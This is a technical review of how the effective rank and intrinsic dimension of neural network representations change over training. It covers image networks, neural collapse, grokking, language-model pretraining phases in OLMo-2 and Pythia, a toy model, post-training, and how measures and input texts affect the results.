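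Compression most directly means that a few directions take a larger share of the variance, so effective rank falls. It can also mean that the task needs fewer directions, which one can test by deleting directions and checking whether the network still performs the task. Or it can mean forgetting, where inputs that the network used to distinguish become alike, which only measurements on the old inputs can show. If one direction of the residual stream grows tenfold while the rest stay the same, variance concentrates, but the network may still need every direction and may have forgotten nothing.

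### Image networks before transformers

Most of the early evidence comes from convolutional networks, the standard image models of the 2010s, and much of it concerns intrinsic dimension rather than effective rank. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbors. On a d-dimensional surface, the chance that the second neighbor is more than twice as far away as the first is 2 to the power −d. That is one half on a curve and about one in a thousand on a ten-dimensional surface, so the ratios of these distances indicate the dimension.

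In 14 networks already trained on ImageNet, the intrinsic dimension rose over the early layers and then fell. In the last hidden layer, which has 512 to 4,096 units, it was between about 12 and 25. These measurements compare layers within trained networks, so they don't show how training changes the dimension. To isolate the effect of training, Ansuini and colleagues compared a trained VGG-16, a common image network, with a randomly initialized one. Training had lowered the dimension of the last hidden layer but greatly raised that of the middle layers. When they followed a VGG-16 during training on CIFAR-10, the dimension of the last hidden layer dropped at first and then slowly rose.

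Effective rank may not have fallen in these networks. The same team counted the principal components needed to cover 90% of the variance, a linear measure like effective rank. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16 the count was about 200, while the intrinsic dimension was about 18, and the count varied across the layers in much the same way in the trained and the random network. After training, the points lay on a curved surface with fewer coordinates, but there is no sign that their variance had concentrated. The low intrinsic dimension does seem to reflect real learning, because the dimension grew in the later layers when the team trained a small network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which it could only memorize.

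Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a mechanism. Training on small random batches makes the weight updates noisy, and they modeled this as random noise of variance σ² on the weights that read the hidden vector h. For a single output, averaging over the noise adds a term to the squared error:

extra error = σ² × (sum of the squared entries of h)

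The term penalizes every direction of h equally, but only directions that affect the output can also reduce the original error. Suppose a hidden vector has two entries, the output is the first entry, and the target is 1. The vectors (1, 5) and (1, 0) both give the right answer. If σ is 0.1, the extra error is 0.26 for (1, 5) and 0.01 for (1, 0), so training shrinks the unused entry to zero. In general, the network loses the directions that the task doesn't need.

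Recanatesi and colleagues found that adding noise to the weights of a seven-layer network during training made dimension fall more steeply from layer to layer, as the theory predicts. Their results for ordinary networks were more mixed. They estimated intrinsic dimension within each image class at a small scale, from nearest neighbors, and at a larger scale, from distances along the surface the representations form. Training lowered the small-scale dimension in the final layers, but in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 it raised the large-scale dimension in every layer.

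Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, found that deeper networks tend toward embeddings of lower effective rank. They conjecture that in deeper networks, a larger share of the possible weight settings gives low-rank embeddings. This bias concerns depth and does not by itself imply that rank falls during training, because a deep network could start at a low rank and stay there.

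Rank did fall over time in reinforcement learning. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to estimate future rewards, using targets from earlier copies of the same network. As the updates accumulated, the rank of the learned features dropped, and performance typically dropped with it. Variance concentrated here too, but the agents appear to have lost directions they needed.

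### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is the extreme case of compression. Papyan and colleagues described it in 2020 in image classifiers that were still being trained after they had stopped making errors on the training data. In the last layer, all the vectors of one class converge to their mean. The class means become equally distant from their common center, with equal angles between them that are as large as possible. They form an equilateral triangle with three classes, a regular tetrahedron with four, and in general a simplex equiangular tight frame. The output weights for each class also line up with its mean.

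If C equally common classes collapse in this way, the variance spreads evenly over C − 1 directions, so every measure of effective rank equals C − 1. With ten classes, the effective rank is 9, which is a large fall if the layer previously varied along 200 directions but a rise if it varied along three. Neural collapse therefore predicts the final rank, but not whether the rank falls or rises to reach it.

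A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each possible next token. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions for neural collapse, and language modeling violates all of them. There are too many classes, because a simplex with C classes needs a width of at least C − 1, and Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens but a width of 4,096. The classes are also very unequal in size, since some tokens are far more common than others. Training usually stops after a few passes through the data, long before the error could reach zero. Finally, the same context can precede different tokens. In TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, over half of the texts start with "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of those continue with a comma. The model must give identical contexts the same vector, and that vector cannot sit at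 several class means at once.

Wu and Papyan still found partial collapse. They trained 230 small models on TinyStories, with widths from 64 to 1,024 and up to 12 layers. In larger models and with longer training, vectors with the same next token clustered more tightly relative to the distances between clusters, and the cluster means spread more evenly over a sphere. But an even spread uses all the available directions, so if a language model collapsed as far as this geometry allows, its tens of thousands of cluster means could fill the whole width, and the effective rank would be high. The finding is evidence of tighter clusters, a kind of compression, but not of lower rank.

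Wu and Papyan's measure of tightness also depends on the scale of the vectors. It divides the variance within classes by the squared distance between class means twice, so doubling the length of every vector cuts the result to a quarter. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that a measure with the same kind of extra factor produced a false trend with model size in an earlier version of that work. Part of the trend in the TinyStories models may therefore come from longer vectors.

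Abrahao instead split the variance into shares, which do not depend on scale, in the second-to-last layer of 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Abrahao grouped hidden vectors by the token that follows them, and grouped these tokens into ten categories. In 13 of the models, 79% to 91% of the variance lay within groups of vectors with the same next token, a share that full collapse would bring to zero. This share showed no consistent trend with size in models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

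Abrahao also proved that some of this variance has to remain, at least for a choice between two tokens. The model's preference for one token over the other depends on the dot product of the hidden vector with the difference between the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. If the preference changes with the context, the dot product must change, and so must the hidden vector. The result is a lower bound:

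D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

Here D is the total variance of the hidden vectors, q is the average probability of the first token, I is the information the context gives about the choice, and R is the maximum length of the difference between the two rows. If the model gives the first token a probability of 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, then q is 0.5, I is about 0.37, and the variance must be at least 1.47 / R². The bound is loose. Across 286 token pairs in four models, the relevant variance always exceeded its bound, with a median ratio of 21.

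The bound concerns the amount of variance, not the number of directions, so a model with low-rank representations could satisfy it. But each pair of tokens has its own difference vector, and choosing between tokens in many pairs could keep many directions in use. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15% to 21% in the first thousand training steps, fell to between 5% and 7% by mid-training, and then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes. Image classifiers tighten their clusters late in training, but most of the early category structure in the Pythia models faded as the models improved.

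### Grokking and the rank of weights

The most suggestive link between falling rank and learning comes from grokking in small transformers. In grokking, a network quickly fits its training examples but does badly on new ones for thousands of steps, then abruptly learns to generalize. A standard task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reproduced grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition and in a 12-layer feed-forward network that classified handwritten digits. Yunis measured the entropy of each weight matrix's normalized singular values, divided by the matrix's rank. In both networks, this measure fell sharply in weight matrices throughout the network as the error on new examples dropped. Yunis notes that a low rank was predictable for modular addition,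 because earlier work had shown that the network's solution uses only a few wave frequencies. No such solution was known for the digit network, so its result is more informative. Earlier researchers had also seen activation rank fall when deep feed-forward networks grokked.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, seems to drive much of the fall in rank. The penalty on a matrix is proportional to the sum of its squared singular values, so it shrinks them toward zero unless they help reduce the error. Without weight decay, the low-rank solution did not develop. But when Yunis trained without weight decay on 90% of the data, rank still fell as the network generalized, so the penalty is not the only cause.

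Yunis found a similar decline in nearly all the weight matrices of larger networks trained for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modeling. Removing the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last left performance close to that of the full network, which is direct evidence that the tasks needed fewer weight directions than the matrices contained. A network trained on random labels ended with higher-rank weights than one trained on true labels. Yunis cautions that language modeling may require memorizing rare words, which could make a truly low-rank solution impossible.

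These results are compatible with those of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, who found a gradual rank increase in the change from the initial weights, because Yunis measured the whole matrix. Suppose a matrix starts with 1,000 equal singular values, and training makes ten of them 50 times as large. The rank of the change in the weights rises from 0 to 10, while the entropy rank of the whole matrix (the exponential of the entropy, as usual) falls from 1,000 to about 400.

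The rank of weights does not determine the rank of activations, so testing whether activation rank falls during grokking requires measuring the hidden vectors directly. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tracked the spectral entropy of the last hidden layer in a one-layer transformer, normalized so that 1 means equal variance in all directions. Variance became concentrated in fewer directions, and the entropy fell below about 0.61 in all ten runs, on average 1,020 steps before the model generalized. In a layer of width 128, for instance, a normalized entropy of 0.61 corresponds to an entropy rank of about 19.

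Truong and colleagues also tried to block the fall by mixing representations during training, which delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. When they also kept the size of the weights on its usual course, the delay was about 8,300 steps. Mixing may disrupt learning in other ways, and they do not claim to have shown full causation. In networks without attention, the entropy fell but the networks did not grok. A fall in rank may therefore be necessary for grokking in their transformers, but it is not enough to produce it.

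The order of events also differs between tasks. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) examines a nested-bracket task and a task that translates commands into action sequences. In one bracket run, the three largest singular values of a query matrix started at 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. By step 20,000 the first was 1.24 and the second was below 0.001, so the matrix had almost exactly rank one. But the gap between the first two values was still small when the models generalized, and most of it opened long afterward under weight decay, so low rank in these tasks looks like a consequence of grokking. Even where rank falls first, timing alone does not prove causation. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this limitation for its own results with an explicit low-rank penalty.

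### Training a language model further

Li and colleagues found that language models lose rank late in pretraining, and models can also lose it during fine-tuning. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2025), in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations*, found that the eigenvalues of hidden activations follow a power law with an exponent below 1. The exponent grows gradually from layer to layer and during fine-tuning, which means that variance concentrates in fewer directions. This doesn't show whether the model needs fewer directions or has forgotten some of what it knew.

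Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, provide evidence on all three. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 28 layers and a width of 1,024, to forecast time series (sequences of measurements such as sales or temperatures). They divided the range of values into 1,024 bins and treated each bin as a token. One copy of the model started from its language-trained weights and another from random ones. At every saved checkpoint, they ran 10,000 held-out windows of 512 values through the model and computed the entropy rank at each layer from the covariance eigenvalues. They left out the first position, whose vectors can distort the result.

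| Starting weights | Inputs for the measurement | Mean rank at the start | Mean rank after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Time series | about 440 | about 10 |
| Trained on language | Time series | about 50 | about 27 |
| Trained on language | Text | about 165 | about 25 |

The random model lost nearly all its rank within 500 steps as its variance became concentrated in fewer directions, and the rank fell in all layers at almost the same time. Roger and colleagues describe a later phase in which useful directions expand, but every layer still ended below its starting rank. The starting rank of 440 came from random weights, so the fall does not mean that the model discarded 430 directions of learned information.

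The language-trained model changed less, and less uniformly. Its early and late layers lost rank, but the middle ones, roughly layers 8 to 17, gained it. The average of 27 doesn't show this difference. Roger and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reuses the middle layers' existing circuits for forecasting and shrinks less important directions elsewhere. These opposite changes, in the same model on the same inputs, are a problem for any simple claim that training compresses a transformer.

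To find out how much the model had to change, they fine-tuned it by training only matrices of rank 4 or 8 added to the attention weights. The random model needed 6.8 times as many steps as the fully fine-tuned language model to reach the same forecasting error, and 5.2 times as many as the low-rank version. Most of the benefit of language training therefore remained when the update to each matrix was limited to a few directions. This is evidence about the weight change. A direct test of the activations would delete directions from the hidden vectors and measure the forecasts again.

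The 85% drop in rank on text reflects forgetting, because the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, rose at the same time. The drop alone would not establish forgetting, since a model might predict text well from vectors that vary along only 25 directions. Measuring rank only on time series would have shown a moderate fall from 50 to 27 and missed the larger drop on text.

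These results all come from one small model, one collection of time series and one way of turning numbers into tokens. Fine-tuning on very different data is also a harsh test, and a model that continues to train on text might forget much less.

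## The view that rank falls, recovers and falls again

Li and colleagues found that effective rank drops, recovers and later declines in two families of language models. Studies with other measures and other texts have since found all or part of this pattern. A study that starts late or stops early would cover only part of the curve, which could explain some of the reports of a simple rise or fall.

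### Three phases in OLMo-2 and Pythia

Li and colleagues used two model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia. The OLMo-2 models, from the research institute AI2, have 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 4 trillion tokens. The Pythia models range from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The two families differ in their training data, how they normalize vectors and how they lower the learning rate, but both used the AdamW optimizer and cross-entropy loss. A curve that appears in both is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one dataset, but it could still come from the optimizer or the loss.

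Li and colleagues ran their 15,000 web passages, each up to 512 tokens long, through the model at each checkpoint. From the last token's hidden representation in each passage, they computed the entropy rank on covariance eigenvalues and the spectral decay exponent α.

In the first phase, "warmup", rank drops fast and variance concentrates along a few directions while the learning rate rises. The phase is short relative to the whole run, but in OLMo-2 7B it includes the checkpoint at step 1,000, after about 5 billion tokens. In the second phase, "entropy-seeking", the entropy rank grows two- to threefold and α falls. In the third, "compression-seeking", the rank declines and α rises again as variance gathers along the leading directions. Training minimizes the same prediction error throughout, so the names don't refer to changes in the objective. That error falls almost steadily while the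 rank changes direction twice.

Li and colleagues varied most of their experimental choices to test whether the three phases would persist. They changed the number and length of passages in OLMo-2 1B, measured both model families on other datasets, and repeated the analysis in Pythia models below 1 billion parameters. The phases appeared each time. They also appeared at intermediate layers, which Li and colleagues use to justify tracking only the last layer.

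They repeated the measurements on several subsets of the texts and plotted the standard error, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to the choice of passages. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because each model comes from a single run, and in a second run from different random weights the rank might change direction at different steps. The Pythia models also all saw the same data in the same order, so agreement among the sizes is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

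### Other measurements of the same curve

Song and colleagues provided the most useful check, studying one of the same models, Pythia-1.4B, with different texts, different layers and a different measure. They used 19 of its 154 checkpoints. One was step 0, and the other 18 were spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale from step 64 to step 143,000. The model read the first 2,048 tokens of each of 96 documents, split equally among books, scientific papers and government reports.

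For each document and layer, they computed the participation ratio of the token vectors after subtracting the document's mean vector. They left out the first 16 tokens, the last token and any token whose vector was more than eight times the median length, because a few huge vectors can dominate a covariance matrix. They took the median over the deeper half of the layers and over the documents.

This participation ratio also dropped sharply, recovered and fell again late in the run. Its median over the ten checkpoints from step 6,000 on was about 79, but the ratio at the last checkpoint was 27. The error bars, which reflect the choice of documents, were mostly smaller than the plotted points.

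The agreement between Song and colleagues and Li and colleagues is informative because they measured different kinds of variation. Li and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of separate passages, so their rank describes how texts differ. Song and colleagues compared the tokens within one document. A change in only one kind of variation would have shown up in only one of the studies. But both studied the same training run of Pythia-1.4B, so their agreement confirms the measurement but doesn't show that another run would behave the same way.

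Song and colleagues also measured how far each document's average vector lies from that of the other documents, relative to the spread of tokens within the document. They call this quantity u. With the participation ratio D, it gives an approximate average cosine similarity between two tokens of the same document:

E = u / (√D + u)

A typical u was 1.06 for the checkpoints from step 6,000 on and 0.63 at the last checkpoint. With participation ratios of 79 and 27 respectively, both values give an E of about 0.11. So the tokens of a document did not become more alike on average while the participation ratio fell by two-thirds. Their variance moved into fewer directions, but they still spread to both sides along those directions.

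At step 0, when the weights were random, 89% of the measurements from the deeper layers already lay in the region of u and D that eight fully trained models occupy. But the random network's values were only passing through this region, moving in almost the same direction from one layer to the next, whereas those of trained models hardly drift. A random network and a trained one can therefore have a similar participation ratio for unrelated reasons.

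Almost none of the measurements lay in the region at step 256, but most did at step 512. The tendency to keep drifting from layer to layer disappeared between the same two checkpoints. Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition, an abrupt change. But Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 256 and 512, so the change could have taken anywhere from a few steps to 256.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, tracked entropy rank in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, computing it from singular values on seven sets of 16 to 200 test prompts or passages. The rank collapsed between steps 0 and 128, then partly recovered. In Pythia-2.8B, it later fell from 520 at step 100,000 to 484 at step 143,000.

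That decline of 7% is far smaller than the two-thirds that Song and colleagues found. Differences in models and texts may explain part of the gap, but the difference in measures alone could produce much of it. If a few leading directions grew late in training and the long tail of weak ones barely changed, the participation ratio would fall steeply, while the entropy rank on singular values would fall only slightly. Computing both measures on the same checkpoints would test this.

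Billa also trained small transformers, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and arithmetic, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps. In all six sizes and on all eight tasks, the rank dropped within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. For modular arithmetic, the lowest value was about 2 in both the smallest and the largest model. The rank fell most in the layers nearest the output and least in the earliest layers, in all 32 combinations of task and model that Billa checked. So the phases can differ a lot in strength between layers, although Li and colleagues found them throughout the network.

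*Logic Before Language* (2026) describes the two later phases in separate pretraining runs, which continued for 108.6 billion tokens of language. RankMe rose early while α fell, and later both reversed. The timing and size of the reversals varied between groups of layers. Models that had first trained on formal logic derivations ended up with a much lower RankMe in the middle and later stages than models that started on language. The size of the late decline therefore depends on earlier training as well as on the language data and the loss.

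Some other studies match only part of the curve. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) counted the principal components needed to cover 95% of the variance in small transformers. The count fell to about 10 within hundreds of steps and then slowly grew, even where a ten-dimensional representation left out much of the information useful for prediction. This matches the first drop and the recovery. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) found that the intrinsic dimension of language models, averaged over layers, rose sharply early in training and then declined. This matches the recovery and the late fall, although intrinsic dimension need not follow effective rank.

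### A toy model of the rise and the late fall

Li and colleagues also built and analyzed a simple model to find out which aspects of training are enough to produce the curve. The model has no attention. It multiplies the input by one matrix to get a feature vector with d entries, then multiplies that vector by a second matrix, W, to get a score for each class. The classes stand in for the tokens of a vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each training example has its own input vector, orthogonal to all the others, so a change to one example's features does not directly alter another's.

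In the toy model, some classes are much more frequent than others, just as some words are more frequent than others in text. As in language models, the feature vector is also too narrow to give every class its own direction, which Li and colleagues call an information bottleneck.

In the simulation, the frequent classes separate first, and the main directions of the features line up with those of W. This corresponds to the warmup phase. The features then spread out, the model becomes more confident about the frequent classes, and the effective rank rises. The rare classes separate last, when no direction is free, so they must share directions already in use. After about 200 steps, the leading eigenvalue outgrows the second, and the rank falls.

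Li and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time:

| Class frequencies | Width | Loss | Effective rank after warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | Too narrow for the classes | Cross-entropy | Rises, then falls |
| Equal | Too narrow for the classes | Cross-entropy | Keeps rising |
| Unequal | 3 features for 4 classes | Cross-entropy | Keeps rising |
| Equal or unequal | Unchanged | Squared error | Rises and soon levels off |

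The three features in the third row are enough for four classes. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so n classes need only n − 1 directions. The bottleneck therefore occurs only when the width is below n − 1. Language models meet this condition because their vocabularies are many times larger than their widths. With squared error and unequal classes, the model learned only about the most frequent classes.

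These controls show that, in this model, the late fall occurs only with unequal frequencies, a bottleneck and cross-entropy. Language models may lose rank for other reasons, since a transformer could compress its representations in other ways.

### What the growth equation explains

The mathematical part of the argument concerns how fast each direction grows. Let F be the table of feature vectors, with one row per example, so that the scores are FW. Let A be the table of errors, that is, the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct class. Gradient descent with learning rate η changes the two tables as follows:

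dF/dt = −ηAWᵀ

dW/dt = −ηFᵀA

From these equations, FᵀF and WWᵀ change at exactly the same rate. If they are equal at the start, they stay equal, and F and W then have the same singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, along the same directions in feature space. Each such direction i also has a pattern uᵢ across the examples, from F, and a pattern zᵢ across the classes, from W. Projecting the first equation onto direction i gives

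dσᵢ/dt = η gᵢ σᵢ, with gᵢ = −uᵢᵀAzᵢ

The factor gᵢ measures how well the remaining errors match direction i. It is positive if strengthening that direction would reduce the error.

Li and colleagues emphasize the σᵢ on the right-hand side, which makes a direction grow faster the stronger it already is. Training therefore tends to encode new information along directions that are already dominant. They describe this proportional growth as part of the cause of the late compression.

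Proportional growth cannot change the effective rank by itself, however. Dividing the equation by σᵢ and comparing two directions gives

d/dt ln(σ₁/σ₂) = η(g₁ − g₂)

If g₁ and g₂ are equal, the ratio of the singular values never changes. If the same holds for all directions, each keeps its share of the variance and every measure of effective rank stays constant. The rank can fall only if the relative growth rates differ, with the strong directions growing faster in relative terms. Two singular values that start at 2 and 1 illustrate this:

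| Change | σ₁ | σ₂ | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 1.47 |
| Both double | 4 | 2 | 1.47 |
| First quadruples, second doubles | 8 | 2 | 1.12 |
| First doubles, second quadruples | 4 | 4 | 2.00 |

In the second row, the first singular value gained twice as much as the second in absolute terms, and the rank did not move.

The controls lead to the same conclusion. The growth equation also holds for squared error, if A contains the predicted scores minus the targets, and it holds with equal class frequencies and without a bottleneck. Growth was therefore also proportional to size in the simulations where rank rose and never fell, so the difference must come from the factors gᵢ.

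The linear network of Saxe and colleagues shows how those factors can favor a rise. In that network, gᵢ is the gap between the strength of a mode and how much of it the network has learned. The gap shrinks to zero for the strong modes first, and the weaker modes catch up. With cross-entropy, the errors never quite reach zero, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1, so a strong direction can keep growing. If the rare classes must reuse that direction, their errors add to its gᵢ. This is a plausible account of the simulation, but the equation does not establish it. Li and colleagues derive an estimate of gᵢ only for the start of training, when the number of examples in the most frequent class limits its size.

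The derivation also assumes that FᵀF and WWᵀ start equal, which random initial weights satisfy only approximately at best. It applies to uncentred vectors, whereas researchers normally centre the vectors before measuring rank in language models.

The tiny width is a bigger limitation. The simulation follows only two eigenvalues, so its effective rank must lie between 1 and 2. All measures of effective rank must also rise and fall together, because the spectrum has only one free number, the share of the leading direction. In a real model, the leading direction can grow while hundreds of weak directions also gain variance, and the measures can then disagree. The toy model therefore cannot predict whether the late fall in a language model involves one dominant direction, a few dozen of them or the loss of many weak ones. Li and colleagues leave the extension to full transformers for future work.

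### Does rank oscillate?

A curve that falls, recovers and falls again has one minimum and one maximum. None of the studies above shows oscillation in the strict sense, which would require several falls and rises, each larger than the measurement error, and preferably in more than one training run.

The best hint comes from OLMo-2 7B. Li and colleagues write that further expansion and compression phases may appear with more pretraining, and cite the later stages of this model's run as an example. Because this is a single run of one model, standard errors over different texts can show that a late bump is a real property of those checkpoints, but not that another run would have one.

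They also fine-tuned a series of OLMo-2 1B checkpoints and found that rank rose with the amount of pretraining, although in the three-phase account it falls late in the run. The checkpoints may have come mostly from the expansion phase, or the 1B model may have had a late expansion.

Pythia's training may have ended too early to show more cycles. It covered about 300 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the 4 trillion in the OLMo-2 runs. If a second expansion takes trillions of tokens to appear, Pythia models of any size provide no evidence for or against one.

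Abrahao found a pattern closer to a repeated movement in the Pythia models, with an early peak, a fall and a partial recovery, but it was in the share of variance between categories of next tokens, not in rank. The share first rose abruptly at steps 32 to 64, and in the four model sizes with a recovery, it grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. Abrahao repeated the analysis on OLMo-2 with four criteria fixed in advance. Three were met, and the low point came at the same token count as in Pythia.

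The variance between ten categories fills at most nine directions, so effective rank could fall a little as that variance's share of the total grows. But the late recovery in this share adds only a few percent of the total variance, so it could explain at most a small part of a late fall in rank. It is also a partial recovery in some models, not a repeating cycle.

Widely spaced checkpoints can hide cycles in rank. Detecting a cycle requires at least one checkpoint near its top and one near its bottom, and distinguishing it from a single stray value requires several more. After step 1,000, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so cycles shorter than about 2,000 steps are missed or can be mistaken for slower ones. The checkpoints Song and colleagues selected are much sparser at the end, at steps 64,000, 96,000 and 143,000. This selection suits a search for large changes on a logarithmic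 scale, but the participation ratio could have fallen and risen several times between those checkpoints without being detected.

OLMo-2 has no public checkpoints between steps 0 and 300. Billa found that the collapse in Pythia was over by step 128. A collapse that quick in OLMo-2 would fall entirely within the gap, and the checkpoint at step 300 might already show part of the recovery. The gap is also why Abrahao could date the sudden growth of category structure only in Pythia.

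Faulty checkpoints can also distort a curve. Abrahao found that some Pythia-2.8B checkpoints labeled as different training steps loaded identical weights without warning. A plot of rank against those labels would show a false plateau followed by a jump. Comparing the weights of neighboring checkpoints before measuring rank would catch the error.

A convincing test for oscillation would need closely spaced checkpoints over trillions of tokens, from at least two runs with different random starting weights and data orders. If both runs reached a second minimum at about the same point, it would be unlikely to be due to chance. If the extra rises and falls came at different points, they would look more like the ordinary fluctuations of a single run.

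### Rank after pretraining

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further to make it follow instructions and solve problems. Li and colleagues tracked the rank through the three stages of post-training that AI2 used to build a Tülu 3.1 model from Llama-3.1-8B.

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on requests paired with good answers. The second, direct preference optimization, takes pairs of answers to the same request and trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. In the third, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and a program rewards those it can confirm, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. RankMe rose steadily during the first two stages and fell steadily during the third.

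Li and colleagues suggest that the directions added during supervised fine-tuning hold details of the particular instructions and answers in the training set, and that the rewards in reinforcement learning strengthen a narrower set of behaviors that the model already had. They link these changes to how well the models handle unfamiliar requests and how varied their answers are.

Their explanation for preference optimization rests on the form of the loss. Let r₁ be the model's score for the preferred answer and r₂ its score for the other. A score is a multiple of the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since the start of this stage. The loss for one pair is then

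−ln[exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))]

This has the same form as a contrastive loss with a single non-matching example. Such losses train image networks to tell matching pictures from non-matching ones. Contrastive training is known to raise the rank of image representations, so Li and colleagues expect the same here.

The analogy is weaker than the matching formulas make it look. In image networks, the scores are similarities between representation vectors, so the loss directly pushes the vectors of different pictures apart. In preference optimization, the scores are probabilities of whole answers. The model can change these probabilities in many ways, some of which require no new directions in its representations.

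Further training does not always raise rank. When Liu et al. and Roger et al. fine-tuned models, variance became more concentrated overall. Whether rank rises or falls seems to depend on the new data and the objective, and probably also on the texts used to measure it.

Li and colleagues measured rank on passages of web text, not on the model's own answers. Post-training could affect the two differently. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that training on long chains of reasoning might leave the representations of prompts intact while making those of the later reasoning more alike. Rank would then look stable on prompts and fall on answers.

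The same paper compares every checkpoint with both the original model and the preceding stage. The two comparisons may give different results for Tülu, because reinforcement learning came after two stages that had raised the rank. The steady fall during the third stage may have left the rank below that of the original model, or it may only have undone part of the earlier rise. With one model and one order of stages, it is also impossible to separate the effect of an objective from the effect of the stages before it. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model would show whether the fall depends on the two earlier stages.

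## How much the answer depends on the measure and the inputs

The Pythia checkpoints are public, so two researchers who load the same one study identical weights. If their rank curves differ, the cause must be the measure, the input texts or the choice of checkpoints. Pythia is therefore useful for testing whether the conflicting reports reflect differences between networks or only differences in method.

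The worked example with invented spectra showed that the choice of measure alone can produce a disagreement. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) reports a real case, in a network that developed neural collapse. Between the end of pretraining and the onset of the collapse, the number of singular values above a cutoff fell sharply, while the effective rank stayed roughly constant, close to K − 1 for K classes. Training may have suppressed a long tail of weak directions that had barely contributed to the effective rank. The experiment used only three random seeds, one architecture and one dataset.

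### Counting the coordinates of a curved surface

Intrinsic dimension differs from effective rank even more than the effective ranks differ from one another. For example, the curve with coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 500t and sin 500t has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the single number t determines every point. But if t is spread evenly from 0 to 2π, all 1,000 coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so every measure of effective rank equals 1,000.

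The usual estimator of intrinsic dimension is TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbors", which Ansuini and colleagues applied to image networks. It uses the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ of each vector's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbors. Suppose the points lie on a D-dimensional surface with roughly constant density out to the second neighbor. The nearest neighbor is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power D, so the chance that the nearest neighbor is closer than r₂/μ is μ^(−D). This gives the distribution of the ratios:

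P(ratio ≤ μ) = 1 − μ^(−D)

The most likely D for N observed ratios is N divided by the sum of their natural logarithms. If the logarithms average 0.1, the estimated dimension is 10.

At dimension 10, half of the ratios are below 1.07, and at dimension 1,000, half are below 1.0007. The estimate therefore depends on small differences between short distances and describes the cloud only at its finest scale. Random noise about as large as the gaps between neighbors can raise the estimate while adding almost nothing to the total variance.

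Several studies use the PCA count as the linear counterpart. It is the smallest number of principal components that together hold 99% of the variance, and it is very sensitive to weak directions. For the spectrum with half its variance in one direction and 0.1% in each of 500 others, the count is 491, while the participation ratio is 4. For the power law with exponent 1 over 1,000 directions, the count is about 928, higher than any of the effective ranks.

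### Two dimensions in the same model

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) report both numbers for Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*. To control how much the inputs varied, they wrote a grammar for 17-word English sentences with 12 open slots and 50 possible words per slot. They ran 10,000 sentences at a time through each model and kept the last token's vector at every layer.

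The PCA count grew in proportion to the model's width, by about 0.46 for each extra entry in the vector. The intrinsic dimension stayed on the order of ten at every width, with a slope of 0.002. On passages from The Pile, the text collection on which EleutherAI trained Pythia, the slopes were 0.81 for the PCA count and 0.0017 for the intrinsic dimension. Lee and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension is stable across model sizes, which slightly overstates the result. Pythia's widths run from 128 to 5,120, and over that range a slope of 0.0017 adds between 8 and 9 to an intrinsic dimension on the order of ten. The PCA count grows far more over the same range, by about 4,000 directions.

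Lee and colleagues then shuffled the words within each sentence. In the fully trained models, this lowered the intrinsic dimension and raised the PCA count. They propose that the PCA count reflects the superficial variety of the word strings, while intrinsic dimension reflects the meaning a model builds from them. To test this, they compressed each set of sentences with the file-compression program gzip. In seven of nine models, the PCA count closely followed the compressed size (rank correlations of 0.86 or more). Intrinsic dimension had no consistent relation to compressed size.

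The rise in the PCA count may have a simpler cause. Every sentence from the grammar ends with a job, one of 50 words, whereas a shuffled sentence can end with any of its words. That alone will increase the variety in a measurement that uses only the last token. It would not explain the fall in intrinsic dimension.

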